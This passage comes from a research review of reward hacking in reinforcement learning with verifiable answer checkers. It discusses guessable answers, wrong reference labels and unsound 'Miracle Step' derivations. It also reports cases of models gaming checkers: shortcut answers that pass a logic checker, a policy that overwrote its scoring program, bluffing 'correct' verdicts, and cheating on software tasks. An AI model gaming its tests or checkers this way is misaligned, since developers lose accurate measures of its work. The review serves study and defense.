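| The checker runs an answer as code | Block suspicious commands | Parse a fixed set of mathematical symbols and never run the text | Rejects notation outside that set |

All these changes reduce the variety of answers the checker can accept, so developers may have to leave out problems whose answers don't fit the required form. A dataset restricted to whole-number answers would contain no questions that ask for a formula, so a policy trained on it would get less practice deriving one. For complicated mathematical objects, a canonical form may be hard to define or hard for the policy to produce.

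Gaia2 required answers to pass the style check in addition to the existing checks, whereas in *CWM* an answer earns the reward if either of two checkers accepts it. Adding a requirement cannot make a verifier accept a wrong answer that it used to reject, but the style check still relied on a language model that a policy might learn to fool.

Some developers instead keep updating the reward model during training, as in PRIME and *Cooper*. *Cooper* relies on the high precision of rule-based checks. If the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the rules accepted, the updates could teach the reward model to accept them too.

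A canonical form doesn't prevent errors in the steps before the comparison. NVIDIA's condensed example for multiple-choice questions searches for the word "answer" followed by a colon and a single letter, ignoring case. From "answer: a careful count gives C", it would extract the word "a" as choice A and accidentally reward the policy whenever A was the stored answer. Because the final comparison is exact, exploiting this mistake would earn no more reward than guessing A every time. Formal proof checking removes the comparison of answers, but it has its own flaws.

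Even a very reliable mathematics verifier prevents exploits only on the problems it scores, and developers often train on mathematics and other tasks in the same run. The GLM team had carefully tuned their verifier for science and mathematics, but their verifier for multi-image questions was weak, and the policy learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled it. After step 150, the reward on science and mathematics stopped improving, and scores on related benchmarks, including MathVista, dropped sharply.

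## Guessable answers and wrong reference labels

A checker can judge every equivalence correctly and still reward responses that don't solve the problem. If a question has four options, a policy can guess the right one. If the reference answer is wrong, this checker rewards responses that repeat the mistake and rejects every correct one. Hardening the equivalence rules fixes neither flaw, because both are in the data.

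### The odds of a lucky guess

Suppose a policy can't solve a four-option question and picks a letter at random in each of eight rollouts. All eight guesses are wrong with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so at least one rollout earns a reward about 90% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of answer, assuming every possible answer is equally likely.

| Possible answers | Chance per guess | At least one reward in 8 | At least one reward in 16 |
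|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Four options | 25% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 99 | 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A group in which every rollout fails contributes nothing to the update, so guessable questions influence training more than open-ended ones of the same difficulty. If a batch contains 100 four-option questions and 100 open-ended ones, and the policy can't solve any of them except by guessing, about 90 of the four-option groups will contribute to the update and almost none of the open-ended groups will.

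Much of the effect of those updates cancels out. On average, two of the eight guesses are right, and training reinforces the reasoning written before them, however bad. But similar reasoning on the next question will probably lead to a wrong letter, and training will discourage it. The effect resembles that of random reward errors, which mostly slow learning.

Some effects of guessable answers don't cancel out. If B is the right letter more often than the others, the policy can learn to prefer B. It can also learn to give up early on hard questions. If a full solution is right 15% of the time and otherwise runs out of space, while a quick guess is right 25% of the time, guessing gets more reward on average. Training then favours responses that skip the working. If the same question asked for a whole number from 0 to 999, the full solution would get 150 times as much reward on average as a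 guess.

Guessing can also stop a policy from learning altogether. If the policy always answers "true", all eight rollouts on a question get the same reward, whether the statement is true or false, so the question no longer changes the policy.

### Removing questions that invite guessing

In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for reinforcement learning and excluded closed questions because a model can guess their answers without the right reasoning. They started from 643,374 problems, and their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice, 5,375 yes/no and 949 true/false questions. They also rewrote 47,010 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which make up almost a fifth of the final 251,122 problems.

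The team refined each filter until hand checks showed precision and recall of at least 90%. If the multiple-choice filter only just met that standard, it missed about 12,000 to 13,000 questions, though other filters may have removed some of these.

An open-ended question can still be easy to guess. "How many real solutions does this equation have?" is not multiple choice, but 0, 1, 2 and 3 would cover most of the answers. A developer can test for this by asking a model for the final answer without any working, and removing the problem if any of several attempts is right. With eight attempts, random guessing would remove 57% of problems whose answers are spread evenly from 0 to 9. The test would also remove problems that are easy to solve. Because a more capable model may guess better, the developer would have to repeat the test for each new policy.

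### Turning answers into integers

*DAPO* (2025) describes a dataset of about 17,000 problems, all selected or rewritten to have integer answers because programs can parse integers easily, while formulas lead to parsing errors. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question so that the answer became a + b + c.

This allows exact comparison and removes the need for tolerances and symbolic simplification. But it can make the answer easier to guess. If the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new answer is 10. A policy that cannot solve the problem now has to guess one fairly small number instead of three.

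The conversion can also hide mistakes. A policy that wrongly derives (1 + √7)/2 also gets 10, and 36 ordered triples of positive integers add up to 10. The rewritten question must also ask for the simplest form, because (6 + √20)/4 equals the original answer but gives 30.

How much this matters depends on which integers occur, and especially on how often the most common one does.

### Right answers without a derivation

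A policy can also do much better than a blind guess without working out the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, rewarding only the final answer. Four annotators then examined its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the flaws into six types.

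| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
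| Irrelevant errors | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A Miracle Step is more worrying than forgetting to rule out x = 0, because the answer apparently came from somewhere other than the working. A student who forgot that case may have solved the rest of the problem.

Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 top-ranked candidates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, whereas 64 different random numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer to an AIME problem only 6.4% of the time. The model's candidates included the right answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other unsound solutions.

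The team think memorisation probably contributes. The model may have seen a problem and its answer during pretraining, and later recalled the answer but not the derivation. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and the annotators found only 21 Miracle Steps. The candidates are also consistent with estimation. For a problem whose answer was 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which could come from a rough calculation or an imperfect memory.

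If the developer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer with a Miracle Step is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out. A checker given only the final answer can't distinguish recall from derivation, so training reinforces both equally.

The distinction between a sound solution and a correct final answer matters most when a model gets many attempts. After training, the policy produced at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts for only 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. Scores based on final answers alone were much higher, but they mean little with so many attempts, because random guesses from 0 to 999 would hit the right answer at least once on 64% of problems.

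More capable models made the same kinds of mistakes, though less often in some cases. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small policy had come from an unsound solution. They found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the team picked problems that encourage unsound solutions.

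### A reward for the reasoning

Mang and colleagues then trained a policy with a reward for the whole solution instead of the final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, such as checking that a division is valid. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against those criteria, and this score was the reward.

The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across the evaluation, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The team attributes the increase to longer solutions, which have more steps that can go wrong.

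Gemini also judged which solutions were sound in these comparisons, so the policy might have learned to produce solutions that Gemini accepts, whether or not they are sound. The team checked Gemini's judgments against those of human annotators and found that they agreed well and did not favor the policy trained on the new reward. This makes the improvement fairly credible.

However, the reward again comes from a language model that a policy might learn to fool. Of the solutions with the top score, 17.6% were unsound. The team acknowledge that the scorer stays fixed while the policy changes, and 200 steps is a short test. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned judge seemed to work well until about iteration 450. A developer could limit the risk by requiring a correct final answer as well as a good score.

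### Gains from meaningless rewards

Memorised answers may also explain a strange result about rewards that carry little or no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
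| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In this case, rewards assigned by coin toss produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although under the theory of random errors they should produce no systematic change. Random rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, whose performance mostly stayed the same or got worse.

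Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a useful habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of responses before training and over 90% afterwards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

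They also explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could make a model more likely to give a memorised answer. GRPO clips the change in each token's probability, typically at 20% in either direction. If a token already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore can't limit an increase for that token but can still limit a decrease. As a result, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely, which would include the tokens of memorised answers.

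Wu and colleagues tested the idea by generating new arithmetic problems the model couldn't have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers over correct ones ruined it.

The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains. Long calculations differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, and a habit of writing code that can't run may help less with them. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers in that test, instead of an all-or-nothing reward. Prompt format explains part of the original gain too. Qwen is less accurate at the start when the prompt uses a chat format, and much of the improvement only brought it back to its level without that format.

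Gupta and Joshi describe another study that found gains in models other than Qwen and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain those gains. They consider the cause unresolved.

Whatever the cause, a large gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a checker works well. Newer problems give a clearer test. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

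### What wrong labels cost

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of the supposedly wrong labels behind the 24.1-point gain were correct, which weakens the gain as evidence that reference labels hardly matter. Shao and colleagues had taken the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers, using those that disagreed with the reference. Some references listed only one of several valid answers, and the checker also missed some answers that were equivalent to the reference, a familiar kind of false negative.

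Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then used Math-Verify and GPT-5 to compare the labels with those answers. They removed the 16.4% of labels judged correct and kept 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge.

Some correct labels may have survived. Zhu and Kang found 8 correct labels in an initial random sample of 20. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a sample of that size would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Any remaining correct labels would make the experiment understate the harm.

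They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems than when trained on correct labels. It did no better than a policy rewarded for putting anything in a box. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of wrong labels is safe. The trend supports them, but the 1.5-point loss with 10% wrong labels is small for these tests. The 2024 and 2025 AIME sets together contain only 60 problems, so one problem changes the combined score by 1.7 points.

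Using labels that were all wrong lowered the score by only about 10 points, probably because the labels were the answers the model already gave most often. Rewarding those answers makes the policy more consistent, and on other problems its most common answer is often right. However, when the policy had several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1 points fewer than the untrained model. Its responses were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of a policy trained on correct labels.

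Random labels did much more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. With these labels, a reward nearly always goes to a single rollout in a group of 16 that matched the label by chance, so the policy makes large updates towards whatever that rollout contained. The learning rate, five times that in *DAPO*, may have made this worse.

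Changing the training algorithm didn't help. With half the labels wrong, five alternatives to ordinary GRPO all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. One was Cai and colleagues' correction for verifier errors, which failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate. That correction assumes random errors, but a wrong label makes the verifier reject the correct answer to the same problem every time.

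When a problem's reference label is wrong, the false negative rate for that problem is 1. The index J for the problem is therefore negative if the policy sometimes gives the wrong answer in the label, even if J is high for the whole dataset.

Gupta and Joshi contrast these losses with a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without reversals. They attribute the apparent conflict to the type of error. But that loss of 3.8 points is similar to the loss of just over 3 points that Zhu and Kang found on the same benchmark with half the labels wrong. The results therefore differ less than the terms "robust" and "destructive" suggest, though the models and training methods were not the same.

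### How many references are wrong?

There is little direct evidence of how common wrong labels are in the mathematics datasets now in use. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of about 20% for PRM800K, a set of human judgments about individual solution steps, and 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They give no comparable rate for Big-Math, DeepScaleR or the *DAPO* dataset.

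The 16.4% from Zhu and Kang describes labels that were supposed to be wrong, taken from problems where a model and the reference disagreed, so it is not such a rate. GPT-5 Pro found incomplete references for 9.0% of those problems, and a random sample of DeepScaleR would probably contain fewer incomplete references.

Mang and colleagues provide another indirect clue about how many reference answers are wrong. They drew 10,000 problems from Polaris, a mathematics training set, and discarded those where Gemini's answer didn't match the reference, which left about 9,000. Gemini must have been wrong on some of the discarded problems, so the share of wrong references is probably below 10%, unless Gemini often gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

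A manual audit outside mathematics found many more errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is the best evidence that naturally occurring label errors can harm large models, but database questions are often ambiguous in ways that competition problems aren't.

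Checking reference labels against model solutions can remove some bad labels, but it leaves the ones that are easiest to exploit. Albalak and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem with Llama-3.1-8B and a few more with a much larger Llama model. For most of their sources, they kept a problem only if at least one solution matched the reference label. This should catch many misprints, since models are unlikely to reproduce them. But a wrong label that matches a common mistake will usually pass, as Albalak and colleagues acknowledge, and a policy can make the same mistake. The check also discards correctly labeled problems that neither model can solve.

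### Memorising, predicting or losing reward

Most simply, a wrong label denies a more capable policy reward for a correct answer. If 5% of the references are wrong in unpredictable ways, a policy that solves every problem can earn at most 95% of the available reward. Its rollouts on a mislabelled problem are usually all marked wrong, so those groups have no effect on training. Errors of this kind should matter less as the policy improves.

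A policy that trains for longer has more chances to memorise wrong reference answers. The *DAPO* runs used 512 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. At that rate, one pass through 17,000 problems takes about 33 steps, and 1,000 steps produce about 480 responses to each problem. If the policy gives the wrong reference answer once in 1,000 responses, it has a 38% chance of giving it at least once in those 480. In a run of three passes, like Zhu and Kang's, the chance is only about 5%. Once the wrong answer appears, training reinforces it strongly because no other answer to that problem is rewarded. But a memorised answer works on only one problem, so memorising it would inflate the training reward without necessarily harming accuracy elsewhere.

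Predictable errors may be more serious. Suppose one source of problems routinely omits negative solutions, so that the stored answer to x² = 9 is just 3. A policy can learn to omit negative solutions on every problem from that source, including new ones. A more capable policy might recognise the source from the wording of its problems and omit negative solutions only there, which would leave its scores on other tests unchanged.

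Researchers have measured only part of this. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy's average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones. They describe this as the model exploiting its own flawed tendencies. However, the wrong labels were answers the model already favoured. If a policy gives a certain wrong answer half the time and the right answer a fifth of the time, its reward is 150% higher with the wrong label than with the correct one before any training. The result shows that a policy easily collects reward for mistakes it already makes, but not that it learned to predict someone else's. The BIRD experiment used natural errors, but it compared only the trained models' accuracy, not how often they reproduced the faulty references.

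To fill this gap, a researcher could introduce a consistent error into the labels from one source and an equal number of random errors into the labels from another, then train policies of different sizes. Policies that repeat the consistent error on new problems from the first source have learned to predict it, while policies that reproduce wrong labels only on their training problems have memorised those labels.

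Developers can look for signs of both in ordinary training records. If a capable policy gives the same answer in 15 of 16 rollouts and never earns a reward, the label is worth checking by hand. If the policy later switches to the stored answer without a valid derivation, it has probably memorised that answer.

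## Whether stronger policies exploit checkers more

Whether a stronger policy exploits its checker more seems to depend on whether its strength comes from initial capability, longer training or more computation per answer. Policies exploited a flawed logic checker more when they were trained longer or used more computation per answer. In the few direct comparisons, however, larger language models did not exploit their verifiers more than smaller ones. None of these studies compared stronger and weaker policies against a hardened mathematics checker.

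### Abrupt changes in earlier systems

The worry that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more is older than RLVR. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents trained in simulation to control traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, give insulin to a patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. The study used nine flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

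In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

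If answer checkers failed this abruptly, tests with a small policy would give no warning about a slightly larger one. But in the traffic task, stopping the car earned more than merging, so even an agent that could merge perfectly gained by exploiting the flaw. With an answer checker, an accepted wrong answer earns only the same reward as a correct one, so a policy that reliably solves a problem gains nothing by exploiting the checker on it, unless the checker rejects some of its correct answers.

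Greater capability didn't always do harm in these simulations. One Riverraid reward paid the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was a high score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

Network size and training time could also have different effects. With a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues report no such fall when they used larger networks with what appears to be the same reward.

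### More computation per answer

The logic checker that rewarded lists of labels comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Each task describes some trains and their directions, and the model has to write a rule that explains the directions. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each listed train, so it also accepts an answer that just says train 0 goes east.

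The team counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed this test but failed after they renamed the trains and cars. They gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, split evenly across four difficulty levels. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Tokens per task | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts, all tasks | Shortcuts, hard tasks | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved hard tasks |
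|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 1,200 | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 4,900 | 23% | 32 | 18 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 13,100 | 44% | 83 | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 nano | 6,200 | 3% | 368 | 184 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 9,400 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 16,000 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14,600 | 2% | 13 | 7 | 3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini solved more hard tasks when it used more computation, but it also gave more shortcuts. Because it left fewer tasks unsolved, the share of unsolved tasks with a shortcut rose even faster than the number of shortcuts.

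Helff and colleagues suggest that models use some of the extra computation to find shortcuts. The task makes this unusually easy because the question contains the labels that the checker tests. A model can try a rule on the listed trains, see that it fails, and instead give an answer that is certain to pass. In ordinary mathematics, the question doesn't contain the reference answer, so a policy usually can't test a trick before using it. The closest mathematical equivalent is copying an unevaluated expression from the question into the answer box.

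These tests also used finished models and gave them no reward. They show that more computation can lead a model to use a shortcut, but not that a policy with a larger token limit would learn more shortcuts during training.

About 92% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5 nano accounted for nearly three quarters of the total, but 128 of the other models' 132 shortcuts also came from the harder half.

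Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming. All their models cheated less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems, which they attribute to cheating being harder on difficult tasks. The two results are consistent if the effect of difficulty on cheating depends on whether the exploit also gets harder. Listing trains takes no more insight on a hard logic task than on an easy one. Similarly, a mathematics checker that accepted a lone colon would be equally easy to exploit on any problem, while exploiting one that accepted near misses would require most of a solution. Hard problems should therefore encourage submitting a lone colon much more than submitting a near miss.

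### Longer training

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR produce shortcuts. None of the eight models they class as trained without it produced any. But they presume how OpenAI's models were trained, and two of the three OLMo models, which were trained with RLVR, produced no shortcuts either. The amount of computation could also explain the difference, since none of the eight used more than about 3,500 tokens per task, while every model that produced shortcuts used at least 4,900.

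A comparison within one model family gives better evidence about training length. OLMo 3.1 32B had the same training setup as OLMo 3 32B but more reinforcement learning. The older model used no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and the newer one used 13. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which part of the extra training was responsible. The older model may also use shortcuts at a low rate, since zero in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

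The team's training experiment is stronger evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one against the label checker and the other against the stricter isomorphic verifier, which renames the trains first. In the label-checker run, the gap between the two scores opened only around step 250, so it would not have appeared in a 200-step trial.

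This gap never appeared in the second run, which shows that the stricter checker prevented the shortcut. The team didn't switch checkers during a run, so the result doesn't show whether the stricter checker would remove a shortcut that a policy had already learned. The gap also can't reveal a shortcut that passes both checkers. For example, a policy could describe each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths. That answer would still pass after renaming, even though it isn't the general rule that the task asks for.

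A decline in cheating during training can also be temporary. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Its early attempts failed and became less common, but later attempts succeeded. One policy, Phi-4-mini, eventually hacked 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether policies inherit hacks from the base model or reinforcement learning amplifies them. The logic experiment supports amplification, but the programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* support inheritance, since accepted errors did not clearly grow.

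The difference may come from whether one trick works on many problems, as listing the trains does. If so, longer training makes a hardened mathematics checker less safe mainly when its remaining errors allow such a trick.

### Larger models

GPT-5 gave far fewer shortcuts than the smaller GPT-5 models, partly because it solved more tasks. But even on hard tasks it couldn't solve, it gave a shortcut only about 1% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and 76% for GPT-5 nano. Helff and colleagues think smaller models may understand the purpose of the task less well. This is speculation, because OpenAI's models may differ in training as well as size.

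*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a cleaner comparison of Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same medical questions with the same weak language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected.

At every policy size, the share started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. Changing the judge mattered far more than changing the policy's size. With the stronger judge, the smallest policy's share stayed between 15% and 21%.

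All three policies finished with similar training rewards, but the larger ones scored higher with the reference judges. The gap between training reward and reference score was therefore smaller for them, even though their newly gained credits were no more reliable.

The smallest policy could easily exploit the weak judge's flaws. In about a third of cases, the judge gave full credit for a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them. In the rest, the judge either credited something the response hadn't stated or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policies mostly learned to exploit the same weaknesses more often.

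If a 7-billion-parameter policy can already exploit a flaw, extra capability adds little. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about a hardened checker, whose remaining flaws a small policy may be unable to exploit. The comparison also covered only medical questions and the weak judge, with one run per size. Gao and colleagues' earlier experiments with learned reward models had a similar result, but they compared only two sizes.

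Comparisons across model sizes should also specify whether exploit rates are measured over all responses or only over problems the policy fails to solve. Suppose a small policy solves 40% of problems and uses an exploit on 1% of the rest, or 0.6% of all responses. A larger policy solves 90% and uses the exploit on 5% of the rest, or 0.5% of all responses. The larger policy is five times as likely to use the exploit on a problem it can't solve, but it collects slightly less unearned reward overall.

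### How ability can protect a policy

A capable policy can earn more reward by doing the task, so it gains less from exploiting the checker. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this is enough to prevent exploitation. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), which a program checks. If it answers "correct", it gets the reward without any check.

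Calling a buggy function correct is therefore a bluff that always pays. Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. Looking for the bug pays pr on average, so it beats bluffing when

pr/b > 1

This is only a first approximation, because training also reinforces the answer "correct" on functions that are correct, which can make the policy more likely to call buggy functions correct too. As a result, runs just above the threshold often drifted towards bluffing before they recovered.

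Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven settings, and no run above it ended in a collapse into bluffing. In one setting, a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement followed from given rules. A valid certificate, here a complete list of what did follow, received 1.39 times the reward of a bluff. The model's certificates were valid 66% of the time, so pr/b was 0.92. In three training runs, its share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47%.

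The original model then received extra training with a reward given only for valid certificates. Its success rate rose to 77%, which raised pr/b to 1.07. When trained again with the same tempting reward as before, this improved model remained at least 67% honest in all three runs.

Higher ability may not fully explain the result, because the extra training had also taught the model to handle the other kind of problem, where the statement did follow. Another experiment better isolates the effect of improvement. It compared the usual checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at the model's original success rate, whether or not they were valid. Policies could therefore increase their reward by improving only when the checker tested their work. Below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine matched runs with the checker survived.

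In these experiments, a "stronger" policy is the same small model with more training, not a larger model. The results show that more training doesn't always increase exploitation. It can reduce later bluffing if bluffing can't earn reward early on.

The same reasoning applies to a mathematics reward that lets the model decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering pays on average if

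λ < p/(1 − p)

Bottman and Oblomkov's model was right about 70% of the time on school word problems, so answering should earn more reward on average than claiming ignorance as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 2.3. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit would be 9. A more capable policy can therefore be trained with harsher penalties before it learns to claim ignorance on every problem.

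An ordinary answer checker offers less protection than these examples suggest. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a wrong answer that gets through, so r/b is 1. If a trigger always works, honest work would need a success rate above 100% to beat it. Greater ability then reduces the gain from exploiting the checker but doesn't remove it. The trigger would raise expected reward by 0.9 on a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, but by only 0.05 on one that it solves 95% of the time.

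Giving real solutions a larger reward would help in principle, but a checker can't do this if it can't distinguish them from the exploit. Too large a reward also caused errors in the programming task. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised pr/b to 3, both of their code models labelled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

### Rejected answers from stronger models

False negatives weaken this protection, because a policy gets no reward for a correct answer that the checker rejects. Huang and colleagues measured Math-Verify's recall, the share of correct answers it recognised, for different models. Recall averaged 92% for two long-reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, lower than for weaker models.

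They attribute the decline to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve. If so, recall can fall even though the checker treats every problem as before. Suppose a weak model solves 500 easy problems and the checker accepts 97% of its correct answers. A stronger model solves the same 500 plus 300 harder ones. If the checker still accepts 97% of the correct answers to the easy problems but only 84% to the harder ones, it accepts 737 of the stronger model's 800 correct answers, or 92%.

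Rejecting correct answers makes an exploit more valuable. If a policy solves 95% of problems and the checker accepts 92% of its correct answers, it earns the reward about 87% of the time. An exploit that always works would then add nearly 13 percentage points, compared with 5 if the checker accepted every correct answer. More than half of that gain would come from correct answers that the checker rejects. In practice the gain should be smaller, because training also teaches policies to write answers in a form that the checker accepts.

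The main evidence that stronger models get a larger share of their wrong answers accepted comes from a verifier that works without reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

A verifier that has no reference must judge whether a solution looks right, and stronger models probably make more convincing mistakes. Persuasive reasoning has no effect on a rule-based checker, but a stronger model's wrong answers might be closer to the reference, which would matter if the checker had a loose tolerance. We can infer almost nothing about how often that happens from the fall from 68% to 17%.

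### The limits of the policies tested

Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit one vulnerable judge, but they didn't repeat the run with a stronger policy to test this.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies the related problem of predicting, before training, which published weaknesses in a judge a policy will exploit. Such a forecast could help developers decide which flaws to fix first. If the forecast depends on how easily a particular policy produces the outputs that trigger each flaw, developers would have to repeat it for a stronger policy.

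A larger judge isn't a dependable defense against a stronger policy either. In Huang and colleagues' attack tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the deceptive answers, while the mathematics version of the same model, which had more training in the subject, accepted 12.0%.

The larger problem is that most of the evidence in Gupta and Joshi's review comes from fairly small Qwen models, which are much less capable than the frontier models of 2026.

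The dependence on Qwen matters because model families respond differently to the same flawed reward. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of questions, whereas Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with 40% reversed. If two models of similar size can differ this much, a result from Qwen does not reliably predict how a much larger model from another developer will behave.

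Software tasks provide some evidence about more capable models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would exploit a mathematics checker, because a model working on software can inspect files and extract hidden tests, which a model that only submits a boxed answer can't do.

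Developers could learn something about the effect of model size without training anything. They could sample 100,000 responses from each of several untrained models in one family, run them through a hardened checker, and have a more reliable judge examine the accepted answers. Counting wrong acceptances both per response and per unsolved problem would show whether larger models produce triggers more often or just have fewer unsolved problems on which to use them. If the same trigger appeared across many unrelated problems, developers could then train the small and large models for the same number of responses, with several runs of each, to see whether the larger policy also learns to exploit the trigger faster.

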